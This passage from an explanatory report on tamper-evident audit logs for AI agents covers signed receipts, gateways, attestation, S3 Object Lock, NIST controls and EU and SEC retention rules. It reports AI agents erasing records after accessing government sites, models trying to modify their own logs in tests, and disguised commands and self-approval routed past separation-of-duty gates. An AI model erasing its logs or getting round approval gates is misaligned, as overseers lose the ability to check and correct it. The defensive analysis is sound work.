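The study assumes an honest operator, because whoever runs both logs can rewrite them to match. The model provider's stored copies can make part of that assumption unnecessary. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls in the three-harness GPT-5.5 runs. Every copy matched the second writer's log byte for byte, and the two checks gave the same findings whichever source they used.

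Provider copies aren't always available. For the two harnesses that the researchers added later, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls, although all of those copies matched too. An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has no outside provider. The provider must also be independent of the operator. In the July attack it wasn't, because OpenAI both supplied the model and ran the agents.

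An auditor should get the copies directly from the provider, because an operator that passes them on could leave some out. Even a full set shows only the model's inputs and outputs. It can include the model's request to delete a folder, but it can't confirm that the folder was deleted.

### Signed receipts and replay

Another approach is to make both sides of every exchange keep evidence about the other. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, developed it for computers that belong to different organisations. Suppose one company's agent orders parts from another company:

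1. The buyer's system logs the order, signs the hash of its log up to that entry, and sends the signature with the order.
2. The seller's system checks the signature, logs the order, and returns a signature that covers its own new entry.
3. Each side passes the signatures it receives to the other side's witnesses, which regularly request the log and check that it fits them.
4. The witnesses run a trusted copy of the software on the logged inputs and compare its outputs with the logged ones.

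If the buyer later removes the order from its log, the seller has a signature that proves the order was there. The seller can't invent an order either, because its log entry would need the buyer's signature. *AUDITA* (2026), which applies these ideas to groups of AI agents, notes that an honest participant can also defend itself against any false accusation.

PeerReview's full guarantee requires each participant, or at least one of its witnesses, to be honest. It also requires so many messages that the system was limited to a few hundred computers unless users accepted a small chance of missing a fault. *TNIC* (2025) rebuilds PeerReview on a trusted network card that can reduce the number of messages.

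The replay in step 4 works only if the software always gives the same output for the same input, but AI models usually generate text partly at random. *AUDITA* therefore records the random seed and a hash of the model, following an earlier system that logged random choices. A simpler option is to treat the model's replies as logged inputs and replay only the harness.

In *Accountable Virtual Machines*, Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues extended replay to unmodified software by recording everything that enters a virtual machine, a simulated computer. An auditor replays the recording on a known-good copy of the software and doesn't have to trust the machine's owner or its recorder, because an altered program's outputs won't match the copy's. The method caught all 26 cheats tested in the video game Counter-Strike. It lowered the game's frame rate by 13% and produced about 148 megabytes of log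 per hour.

For an agent, an auditor could use such a replay to detect that someone had modified aider to invent test results. The replay would not expose a fault in SWE-agent itself, because the known-good copy would drop the same tool calls. But the recorded inputs would still contain the missing replies, so the auditor could find the gap by comparing them with SWE-agent's record.

Neither method can show whether a participant reports outside information correctly. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale, which nobody could detect without another station nearby or a satellite image. The same problem arises when an agent misreports what it read on a web page. Receipts also require a second party, so an agent that deletes a folder on its own machine gets no receipt.

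### Gateways and attestation

A gateway can act as the second party if every important action has to pass through it. The gateway in *aiAuthZ* runs separately from the agent and logs its decision on each tool call before allowing or refusing the call. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a separate signing program that holds the agent's credentials. Every call that needs a credential must go through this program, which writes its own log entry whether it signs or refuses.

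Actions that need no credential, such as editing a local file, don't pass through the signing program. The harness can report them, but *Agent Authenticator* labels these entries as reported by the harness, so an auditor can see which ones lack independent confirmation. An administrator can switch the signing program off, but the program regularly sends a signed message to show that it is running, so an interruption leaves a gap that the administrator can't hide.

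*HANSARD* (2026) proposes recorders at five points: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes, and task handoffs. Each recorder numbers its entries, so an auditor can see when one is missing. Numbers assigned by the harness would be weaker evidence, because the harness could omit an action and give its number to the next one. Even with independent recorders, an action that bypasses them gets no number and leaves no gap in the sequence.

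The operator could also modify the gateway. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out that a log can have valid signatures even if someone has swapped the model or disabled a safety filter, because the same software supplies every field. It proposes using evidence from hardware that the operator can't rewrite.

This usually means a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that it can also provide remote attestation, cryptographic proof that specific, unmodified code is running. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) shows how this could work for an agent. A published program handles all of the agent's inputs and outputs. For each response, the hardware signs a fingerprint of that program together with a hash of the request and response.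 The user can then confirm that the published program handled the exchange, even if the agent's code stays secret.

Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that its records are complete. An attested copy of SWE-agent would still drop tool calls, because the released version does. A simple gateway that copies everything passing through it is therefore a better candidate for attestation than a complicated harness. Reviewers could realistically read all the gateway's code. The second writer that Dai and colleagues built took about 230 lines, not counting the rules for each record format.

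## Who can alter or delete the logs?

A second log can expose a false record only if whoever falsified the first log cannot also change the second. That depends mostly on which people, programs and companies have permission to write to each log, change it, delete it or switch it off.

Surapani and colleagues divide the parties to an agent's action into five layers: the user, the operator, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the tools they call. Each layer should have less authority than the one above it, but the power to alter or delete the log doesn't follow that order. The administrator of the build server played no part in the request to free up disk space, yet could probably delete every record of it.

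### What each party can do

The table shows what seven parties can typically do and which control limits each one most.

| Party | Can write | Can change or delete | Can stop | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Messages and tool calls, which the harness records | Any log file its user account can write to | The logger, if the account has administrator rights | A log on another machine, with a credential the agent can't reach |
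| Harness | Every entry | Unsent entries, and stored ones if its credential allows it | Its own recording | Append-only permission and a second writer |
| Machine's administrator | False entries in the harness's name | Everything on the machine | The logger and its network connection | A separate log account with a different administrator |
| Cloud provider | Records of activity in customers' accounts | Anything it stores | The whole service | A copy with another provider |
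| Operator's management | Anything, through its staff | Anything its staff can delete, and whole accounts | Logging, by order or by cutting the budget | A witness or a copy outside the organisation |
| Model provider | Its own copies of inputs and outputs | Only those copies | Its storage of copies, and access to the model | A contract that sets how long it keeps them |
| Auditor | Its own report | Nothing, if its access is read-only | Nothing | Read-only access |

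An agent with a command line can do whatever its user account allows. If the harness runs under the same account, the agent can often edit the harness's log and even the harness itself. Sub-agents need the same limits as the agent, because they may hold their own credentials. The harness adds log entries but never needs to change old ones, so its credential shouldn't allow it to change them.

Administrators are harder to restrict, and the logs also record their actions. myctrl.tools' *Access By Subset Of Privileged Users* reproduces a warning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that privileged users who are under audit may block the audit or modify its records. NIST recommends separating log-management privileges from all other privileges so that fewer people can manage the logs.

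A cloud provider rarely has a reason to falsify a customer's log, but its software will carry out any valid delete command, no matter who sends it, as happened to PocketOS. A model provider may also delete its copies of the log on its own schedule.

Management has the most power to alter or delete logs, because it can change any internal rule that restricts it. US federal agencies also face an outside check. According to *Unauthorized Disposition of Federal Records*, a page from the US National Archives, they must notify the Archivist of any actual or threatened unlawful deletion of their records. The National Archives also receives such reports from journalists and private citizens, so it doesn't depend entirely on agencies to report themselves.

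### Controls on deletion

An append-only credential lets its holder add log entries but not change or delete them. The log server has to enforce this, because someone who controls the agent's machine could remove a limit set there. On Linux, for example, anyone with full administrator rights can remove a file's append-only mark. Append-only permission doesn't stop the harness from adding false entries or filling up the storage.

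Storing the log in a separate account puts it under a different login from the system it records. On Amazon's cloud service, AWS, this also protects the log if someone closes the system's account. AWS warns that closing an account removes the log storage in it, but its activity-recording service, CloudTrail, can continue delivering entries to storage in another account.

Two-person approval means a deletion goes ahead only after two authorised people agree to it. Tenable's *DUAL AUTHORIZATION*, which reproduces an older edition of NIST's text, calls this two-person control. Requiring two people protects against one careless or dishonest administrator, but the protection is much weaker if both report to the manager who wants the log deleted, or if one person can use both logins.

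A delay before deletion, such as Railway's 48-hour grace period, gives people time to cancel. AWS offers a version in which an "event hold" protects a file until someone releases the hold, and for a set time afterwards. If that time is 30 days, someone who releases the hold on 3 December 2026 can't delete the file until 2 January 2027.

Write-once storage prevents anyone from overwriting existing data. myctrl.tools' *Hardware Write-Once Media* lists recordable CDs, DVDs and Blu-ray discs as NIST's examples. NIST notes that this control doesn't cover records before they reach the audit trail, so entries waiting in a buffer can still be altered or deleted. Someone can also lose or break a disc, so the operator still needs a second copy.

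### Write-once storage in the cloud

Amazon's storage service, S3, offers a software version of write-once storage called Object Lock. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes. Both protect a file for a set retention period, but they differ in who can override the lock:

| | Governance mode | Compliance mode |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a locked file early | Users with a special bypass permission | No user, including the account's root user |
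| Shorten the retention period | Users with the bypass permission | Nobody |
| Extend the retention period | Anyone with permission to set retention | Anyone with permission to set retention |
| Remaining route to early deletion | A delete request that uses the bypass permission | Closing the whole AWS account |

Governance mode protects files from most users, but not from a powerful administrator, such as the root user, who has full control over the account. Nor does it protect them from an agent that has found such an administrator's credentials. Bypassing it requires permission and a special header (a line of extra instructions in the request), but the S3 web console adds the header automatically. An administrator with the permission can therefore delete a file by clicking "delete" in the console.

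A legal hold is a separate lock with no end date. AWS says that bypassing governance mode doesn't remove it. But anyone with the legal hold permission can lift the hold, so the operator should not give that permission to anyone who can bypass governance mode.

Either mode locks one version of a file, not its name. If someone deletes the file without specifying a version, S3 reports success and adds a marker that hides the file, but the locked version remains. Someone can also upload a false log under the same name, and that log becomes the current version. An investigator should therefore list every version before concluding that a log is missing or accepting the newest one.

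The retention period also needs protection when a log is uploaded. An S3 bucket, which is a container for files, can have a default retention period, but a period set on an individual file overrides it. A harness with permission to set retention could upload a log with a one-day lock to a bucket whose default is a year. The operator can prevent this by setting a minimum period in the bucket's policy.

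### Closing the account

AWS keeps a compliance-mode log for 90 days after the account is closed, then deletes it. The customer can reopen the account during those 90 days, but the time to react may be shorter in practice because AWS must receive any outstanding payment within 30 days of the closure.

How easily an agent could close the AWS account depends on whether the account is standalone or belongs to an organisation. Closing a standalone account requires signing in to the web console as the root user and can't be done through an API. If the account belongs to an organisation, the organisation's administrators can close it from their own console or with a command. A standalone account is therefore safer against a stolen access key, but the operator loses central management.

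Object Lock also can't stop someone from making the log unreadable by destroying an encryption key that the operator manages. In compliance mode, the operator can't remove a log that it should never have kept, which may conflict with legal duties to delete data.

### What NIST's controls require

NIST Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls for US federal systems. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, reproduces control AU-9 from the catalogue in *Audit and Accountability (AU)*. AU-9 requires an organisation to protect its audit information and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and to alert designated people when it detects any of these. Because AU-9 covers the tools, it also applies to tampering with the logger that leaves the stored log unchanged.

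AU-9 has seven optional additions, which NIST calls enhancements. FedRAMP sorts cloud services into classes, with Class D the strictest of the three listed here, and requires only some of the enhancements:

| Part of AU-9 | Required for FedRAMP classes |
|---|---|
| Basic control | B, C and D |
| 1. Hardware write-once media | None |
| 2. Storage on a physically different system | D |
| 3. Cryptographic protection | D |
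| 4. Log management limited to some privileged users | C and D |
| 5. Two-person approval for moving or deleting logs | None |
| 6. Read-only access for some privileged users | None |
| 7. Storage under a different operating system | None |

A cloud service can therefore meet even the Class D requirements while letting one authorised person delete its logs. NIST also lets organisations decide how often to copy entries to the separate system, and FedRAMP doesn't set a frequency. A daily copy would satisfy the wording, but an agent can take thousands of actions in a day, and the entries recording them could be altered or deleted before they are copied.

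AC-5 requires an organisation to identify which duties need separating and to set access permissions accordingly. According to NIST's explanation in STIG Viewer's *Separation of Duties*, the security staff who manage access permissions shouldn't also manage audit functions. Otherwise, one person could give themselves access to the log, change it, and then remove their access. AC-5 is meant to make abuse difficult without collusion, so it offers little protection when the people in the two roles cooperate.

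The catalogue also has a broader control, AC-3(2), under which two people must approve any privileged command. It is listed in FedRAMP's *Access Control (AC)*. An operator could apply it to closing the log account or destroying an encryption key, which AU-9's rule on deletion doesn't clearly cover. FedRAMP doesn't require AC-3(2) either.

### Separating duties when the worker is an agent

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested whether separate roles can restrain an agent that runs commands on a computer. An action passes through three of them, and the fourth reviews the results:

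1. A planner proposes the action.
2. A policy gate, which follows fixed rules and uses no AI model, allows the action, refuses it or asks a person.
3. An executor checks the approval again and runs the action.
4. An auditor regularly reviews the log and reports anything unresolved.

The agent cannot write to the area that holds the gate, its rules, the log and the auditor. Each approval covers the exact contents of the file that will run and works only once. Without these limits, an agent could get approval to delete the cache folder and then swap in a command that deletes the log. In an earlier version of the system, two of seven such swaps deleted a test file. After Jing fixed the flaw, none of the seven ran.

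The test set had 313 cases, including 54 legitimate tasks and 122 attempts to get a forbidden action past the rules by disguising it. Five of the disguised commands could never have run, which left 117:

| Setup | Disguised actions that got through | Legitimate tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 98.3% | 0% |
| Rules that check the text of a command | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
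| All four roles and a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The four roles alone let almost a third of the disguised actions through. Adding the sandbox, which restricts the files a program can change, cut this to nine of the 117. The sandbox also blocked six of the 54 legitimate tasks, all of which the gate had approved, because it permitted a different set of folders from the gate. Matching the two sets should let some of those tasks through.

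The sandbox results in the table come from a simplified model of its behaviour. Jing also ran 94 of the disguised commands against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five (7.6%) took effect. This is close to the model's 7.7%, but the match offers limited reassurance because the model also predicted five successes among the 94 commands and got all five wrong.

In the real runs, the sandbox blocked writing everywhere outside the agent's workspace, but it blocked deletion only on the drive that held the workspace. One command deleted a test file on another drive without producing an error. An operator who moved the log to a second drive and found that the agent couldn't write there might wrongly assume that the agent couldn't delete the log either. Jing ran these tests on a relocated copy of the system because testing on the live system could have destroyed the gate. Even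 so, with the sandbox switched off for comparison, two commands reached the live system and deleted a protected file, which Jing restored.

Jing also asked three AI models to judge a sample of the cases, telling them to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. By Jing's count, they permitted between 90% and 100% of the disguised actions. That count includes actions for which a model asked for approval, as instructed, because Jing assumed that an agent might approve its own request. Jing counted the gate's requests for approval the same way. The comparison therefore shows what could happen if no person reviews the requests, but it may understate how safe either approach is when a person does.

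The log recorded every step when one program wrote at a time, but it lost 9.7% of entries when two programs wrote at once and 31.3% when eight did. Making the programs take turns and forcing each entry to disk ended the losses, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. An operator whose harness, gateway and executor share a log should test whether simultaneous writes lose entries before blaming an agent for missing ones.

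The study used one Windows computer and left out agents that cooperate with each other. According to an industry analysis cited by Jing, agents can approve their own requests by routing them through one another. Any action that could remove a log should therefore require approval from two people, not two agents.

### Records held by other organisations

An agent's actions also leave records on the websites and services it uses, which are outside the operator's control. These records can be the only evidence available to outsiders. Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, relied on such records when it investigated OpenAI agents that had targeted the Australian government and other organisations between March and September 2026.

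*Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the agents' tactics erased records or made them inaccessible. As far as the company knew, the data the agents obtained from several organisations' test websites was public, but without the missing records it couldn't rule out that the agents had reached sensitive data elsewhere. The investigation took 48 hours and used only public information. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) puts the number of websites at 55 and notes that no outside expert had yet confirmed the findings.

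Some news coverage was more definite about the agents' motives than the company was. The headline of the Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* suggests intent, but the article adds that Asymmetric could not determine whether the cover-up was deliberate. Yeni Safak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites*, which relays the Financial Times' reporting, says the constraints of a test exercise might also explain what happened.

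OpenAI replied that most of the activity it had reviewed so far involved routine research tasks, and that its models often use government websites as authoritative sources. It also said it was reviewing misaligned activity and notifying organisations when it found a potential impact on their systems. None of this explains the missing records. In late August, OpenAI had acknowledged that its models sometimes tried, without success, to erase or modify their own logs during internal tests. Those attempts make a deliberate cover-up more plausible here but don't prove one.

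Asymmetric had neither OpenAI's transcripts, which might show what the agents were trying to do, nor the websites' access logs, which could show what the agents reached.

### More audits, better concealment

In October 2026, the economists Gans and Holden presented a theoretical model in which more frequent audits can deter some violations but encourage better concealment of the rest.

A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows how both effects can occur together. Suppose that a violator who gets caught loses 100 points. Concealing the violation costs 10 points of effort and cuts the chance that an audit will detect it to a quarter. If *p* is the chance of an audit, the expected costs are:

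Open violation: 100*p*

Concealed violation: 10 + 25*p*

Concealment becomes the cheaper choice once *p* exceeds about 13%.

| Chance of an audit | Cost of an open violation | Cost of a concealed violation | Chance of catching a remaining violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 12.5 | 10% |
| 20% | 20 | 15 | 5% |
| 40% | 40 | 20 | 10% |

When the chance of an audit is 10%, anyone who stands to gain more than 10 points breaks the rule openly. Doubling that chance deters those who would gain between 10 and 15 points, but those who would gain more still break the rule and now conceal it, so each remaining violation is half as likely to be detected as before. Audits would have to be four times as frequent as they were originally to restore the original detection rate. An auditor who finds fewer violations after increasing audits therefore can't tell how much of the drop is due to deterrence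 and how much to concealment.

Better protection of the log increases the number of points a violator loses by concealing a violation. If that loss were 40 points, violating openly would be the better choice for the violator at every audit rate in the table. A 40% chance of an audit would then deter anyone who stood to gain less than 40 points, compared with 20 points before.

This reasoning assumes a violator who chooses both whether to break a rule and how hard to hide it, and who responds to the audit rate. The example also assumes that the violator knows that rate, that concealment carries no extra penalty, and that auditors don't get better at detecting it. These assumptions fit a company better than an AI agent, for which it is unclear what would count as a penalty. Gans and Holden's result is also theoretical. It shows that more audits can have this effect, but not how often they do.

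### An operator that controls the log and its verifier

Most of these controls protect the log only from people with less power than the operator. Suppose the operator's management wants to hide the 09:14 deletion. Management controls the accounts, the keys, the log and the verifier, the program that customers use to check whether the log is intact. It can write a new log and seal it correctly, or change the verifier to always report success. Two-person approval won't stop this if both people follow orders, and management can delete a compliance-mode log by closing the account that holds it.

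The auditor should therefore run a verifier on its own machine, built from code it has examined, and use fingerprints that it or a witness saved earlier. The operator then can't fake the result of the check or rewrite entries that those fingerprints cover, but it can still refuse to hand over the log or claim to have lost it.

To prevent that, the operator can send copies to an account that the auditor owns. S3 can automatically copy locked files, along with their retention settings, to another bucket. This works only if the operator can't delete those copies or close that account. Even then, the newest files may not have arrived yet. The auditor would also hold the customers' prompts, so many operators will prefer to share only fingerprints.

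None of this ensures that the original entries are true. To check them, the auditor needs evidence that the operator never controlled, such as Hugging Face's own logs of the July attack. If the agents had stayed on OpenAI's servers, there would probably have been no outside log to compare.

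## How long must records be kept, and when must they be erased?

Many systems delete their logs on a schedule, so an operator that says it no longer has a log may be telling the truth. Some laws set a minimum time for keeping records, but data-protection law can require an operator to erase personal details sooner. Erasing them is awkward when the log is designed to reveal every change.

### What the EU AI Act requires

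The AI Act's logging duties cover high-risk systems, such as those that identify people remotely by their faces. The Act divides them between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Either may operate the log.

Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after its release. Remote biometric identification systems must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The appliedAI Institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data other systems should record.

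Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to Baig and Kazmi, in *Article 19*. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so six months may be too short. If an agent runs on another company's model, that company's copies of the prompts may be outside the control of both the provider and the deployer, and then neither would have to keep them.

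Neither Article 12 nor Article 26(6) mentions hashes, signatures or any other tamper evidence. Bindschaedler and colleagues conclude that Article 12 requires logging but not cryptographic protection. A text file that any administrator can edit would seem to satisfy Article 12's wording. The Act's separate cybersecurity requirements may lead some providers to protect their logs anyway.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

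None of these logging duties applies yet. The duties for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment published nine days before that date, postponed them.

| High-risk system | When the logging duties apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | From 2 December 2027 |
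| Products covered by the laws listed in Annex I | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use or on sale by those dates | Only after a significant change to their design |
| Systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if already in use |

A private company could therefore start using a high-risk system in November 2027 and never come under the logging duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. For AI systems intended for public authorities, the regulation applies the 2030 deadline only to high-risk ones, although Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, applies it to any type.

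The amendment also moves AI in machinery out of the Act's main regime. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements to the EU's machinery law that reflect several parts of the Act, including Article 19 on logs. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

Some other rules took effect on 2 December 2026, including a ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent, but they don't concern logs. A coding agent that clears a build server's cache probably isn't a high-risk system, so the logging duties may never apply to it.

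### Write-once storage or a full audit trail

Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is much more specific about keeping records intact. It applies to broker-dealers, firms that buy and sell securities for customers or themselves. The current text (eCFR, *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*) requires firms to keep some records for at least six years and others, including business communications, for at least three. An email that an AI agent sends to a broker-dealer's customer would probably count as a business communication, but the tool calls that led to it might not.

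A firm that keeps these records electronically can use either of two methods, or a different one for different records:

| | Write-once storage | Audit trail |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone change a stored record? | No | Yes, but the system must be able to re-create the original |
| What must the firm track? | How records and changes enter the system | Every change and deletion, when it happened and, if applicable, who made it |
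| Which system do firms typically use? | A separate one, often kept only for compliance | The one they use for daily business |

With either method, the system must automatically verify that it stores records completely and accurately. The firm also needs a backup system or some other redundancy.

Until 2023, write-once storage was the only option. The SEC added the audit trail because broker-dealers had said their write-once copies were static snapshots, while their business systems were up to date and easier to search (Federal Register, 2022). Regulators usually asked for records from the business systems too.

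Several trade associations wanted a looser rule requiring only "appropriate systems and controls". The SEC refused because it wanted to be able to test whether a firm can produce the original of a record that someone has changed or deleted. An operator could test an AI audit log the same way, by altering a trial entry and asking its staff to recover the original.

The SEC says the audit trail is designed to protect records as well as write-once storage does. But when its staff suspect that someone has altered a record, they ask for the write-once copy. Write-once storage is therefore probably safer against a dishonest insider. An audit trail is only as reliable as the system that writes it, and the rule doesn't specify a hash chain or an outside witness to protect the trail.

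The audit trail may also contain little about an agent's changes. One commenter told the SEC that automated systems, rather than people, often make the changes. The final rule requires the trail to include the time of automated changes, but the identity of an individual only "if applicable". The trail could show that a record changed at 09:14 without showing which agent changed it. The SEC also limited the trail to final records, so a firm doesn't have to keep every draft an agent produces.

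Rule 17a-4 also requires someone with access to a firm's records to formally promise to supply them to regulators, in case the firm refuses to. An outside company used to make this promise, but according to the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), one of the firm's own executives can now make it, which makes the promise less independent.

A cloud provider that stores such records can sign a promise tailored to its services, but only if the firm can reach its records without the provider's help. The backup that Railway recovered for PocketOS would not have met that condition.

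### Logs that expire before the investigation

A law may require records to be kept much longer than a model provider keeps its copies. OpenAI, for example, keeps abuse-monitoring logs of how customers use its models through its programming interface. These logs may contain prompts and responses, and OpenAI normally keeps them for up to 30 days, though it can keep them longer, such as when the law requires it. OpenAI keeps the logs to enforce its own policies, so customers may not be able to get them even within the 30 days.

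Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a blog post, notes that the retention period is zero for customers with zero-data-retention terms. An operator that chooses those terms for privacy also gives up the provider copies that Dai and colleagues used to check a harness's record. Other providers set their own periods, so an operator that uses several models has to check each contract.

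An investigation can easily start more than 30 days after the event. The wrong entries in Let's Encrypt's certificate log, for example, went unnoticed for more than three months.

The operator's own logs may not last any longer. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue describes investigating "shadow AI", employees' use of AI tools without their employer's approval. Firewall logs of connections to AI services are often the clearest evidence of what data left the company and when, but they are usually the first records to disappear, frequently before the investigators arrive.

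Wityak also describes companies that took three days to report that they couldn't find a log or had never stored it. Some believed they were recording certain events when they were not. This is one firm's experience, without figures, but an operator can easily check for the same problem by asking its staff to retrieve a six-month-old entry.

An operator that suspects an incident should immediately suspend scheduled deletion and ask its providers to preserve their copies. It also needs its own copy of what the model received. Darinor recommends saving this just before each model call, because the harness then has the instructions, retrieved documents and stored memories in one place. If space is short, the harness can save a hash of everything and full copies of only the parts hardest to reconstruct. Each entry should also include the version numbers of the model, the harness and the log format,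 so that someone can still interpret it months later.

### Erasing an entry without breaking the chain

Longer retention makes conflicts with data-protection law more likely. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, to have organisations erase their personal data. Suppose M. Okafor, who approved the deletion on the build server, asks the company to erase the record of it. Blanking out Okafor's name would break the hash chain, and in write-once storage it would be impossible.

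The usual answer is to keep the personal data out of the chain:

1. The recorder encrypts the entry's content, called the payload *P*, with a key *k* that it uses for no other entry, and stores the result, *C* = Enc(*k*, *P*), outside the chain.
2. It puts the payload's hash, *H*(*P*), into the chain with a few unencrypted details, such as the time.
3. To erase the payload, the operator destroys *k*. Nobody can read *C* any more, but *H*(*P*) hasn't changed, so the chain still passes every check.

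Bindschaedler and colleagues' Agent Flight Recorder can work this way, but its keys complicate the last step. It derives them from a single master secret using a function called HKDF, which always gives the same output for the same inputs:

*K*_*t* = HKDF(master secret, batch *t*)

*k*_(*t*,*i*) = HKDF(*K*_*t*, entry *i*)

Destroying an entry's key achieves nothing while the batch key *K*_*t* exists, because anyone with the batch key can compute the entry's key again. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say the operator must destroy or replace the batch key. By the same logic, the operator must also destroy or replace the master secret, since anyone with it can regenerate the batch key. The operator would first have to re-encrypt every payload it wanted to keep. Re-encrypting wouldn't break the chain, because the chain contains hashes of the unencrypted payloads.

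Giving each entry an independent random key avoids the problem. At 32 bytes per key, the keys for the 17,613 recovered actions of the July attack would take up about 564 kilobytes, and the operator could erase the record of one action by destroying its key. But the operator would then have to protect thousands of keys from accidental loss instead of one secret.

### Showing an auditor a single entry

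Separate keys also let an operator show an auditor one entry without revealing the others. The operator sends the encrypted payload, its key, the entry's record from the chain and an inclusion proof. The auditor decrypts the payload, hashes it and compares the result with the hash in the record. The auditor then uses the inclusion proof to check the record against the anchored root. The auditor can't work out any other entry's key, because nobody can feasibly run HKDF backwards to get the batch key.

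The auditor still has to know which entries to request. The tool name and time of every call are unencrypted, so an auditor can request, for example, all the database deletions from one afternoon. But the operator may have already destroyed the keys to some of those entries, so each erasure should have its own log entry that shows who destroyed the key, when and why.

Disclosure also limits later erasure. Once an auditor has decrypted an entry, destroying the operator's key doesn't affect the auditor's copy.

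### What survives erasure

The unencrypted details remain after the key is deleted. In Agent Flight Recorder, these include the tool's name, the time and the recorder's identity. If only one employee was using the agent at 09:14, these details could still reveal what that person was doing. An operator can reduce the risk by encrypting more details or recording less precise times, but this makes the log harder to search.

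The payload's hash can also reveal its content if the content is easy to guess. Suppose the payload is a standard sentence containing a nine-digit customer number. Someone who knows the sentence can hash it with each of the billion possible numbers until one matches, which takes less than 17 minutes at a million hashes per second. To prevent this, the logging system can add a long random number *r* before hashing, so that the chain contains *H*(*r*, *P*), and encrypt *r* together with the payload. Destroying the key then makes both unreadable, and guessing the payload from its hash becomes infeasible.

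Copies of the key are harder to deal with. If a monthly snapshot includes the key and the operator keeps snapshots for 89 days, as Railway does, the payload may stay readable for almost three months after it was supposedly erased. A spare master key kept on paper in a safe does not expire. Operators should therefore store entry keys separately from the log and keep backups of those keys only briefly.

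Destroying the key is also an easy way to hide evidence, because the chain still passes every check afterwards, so it needs the same two-person approval as deleting the log. A US broker-dealer couldn't use it on a record that Rule 17a-4 still requires it to keep, because both methods the rule allows keep the original recoverable.

Destroying a key may or may not count as erasure under the GDPR. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that this depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining details can be linked to a person.

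It is also unclear which law takes priority. The GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for data that another law requires an organisation to keep, while Article 26(6) of the AI Act has an exception for cases where data-protection law provides otherwise. datenschutz-notizen, a German data-protection site, treats the six-month minimum as a legal baseline for retention schedules. But until December 2027, operators can't rely on that minimum and need another reason to refuse an erasure request, such as a pending legal claim. It would help to write down that reason and when to review it, as Wityak advises companies to do when they decide not to fix a known risk immediately.
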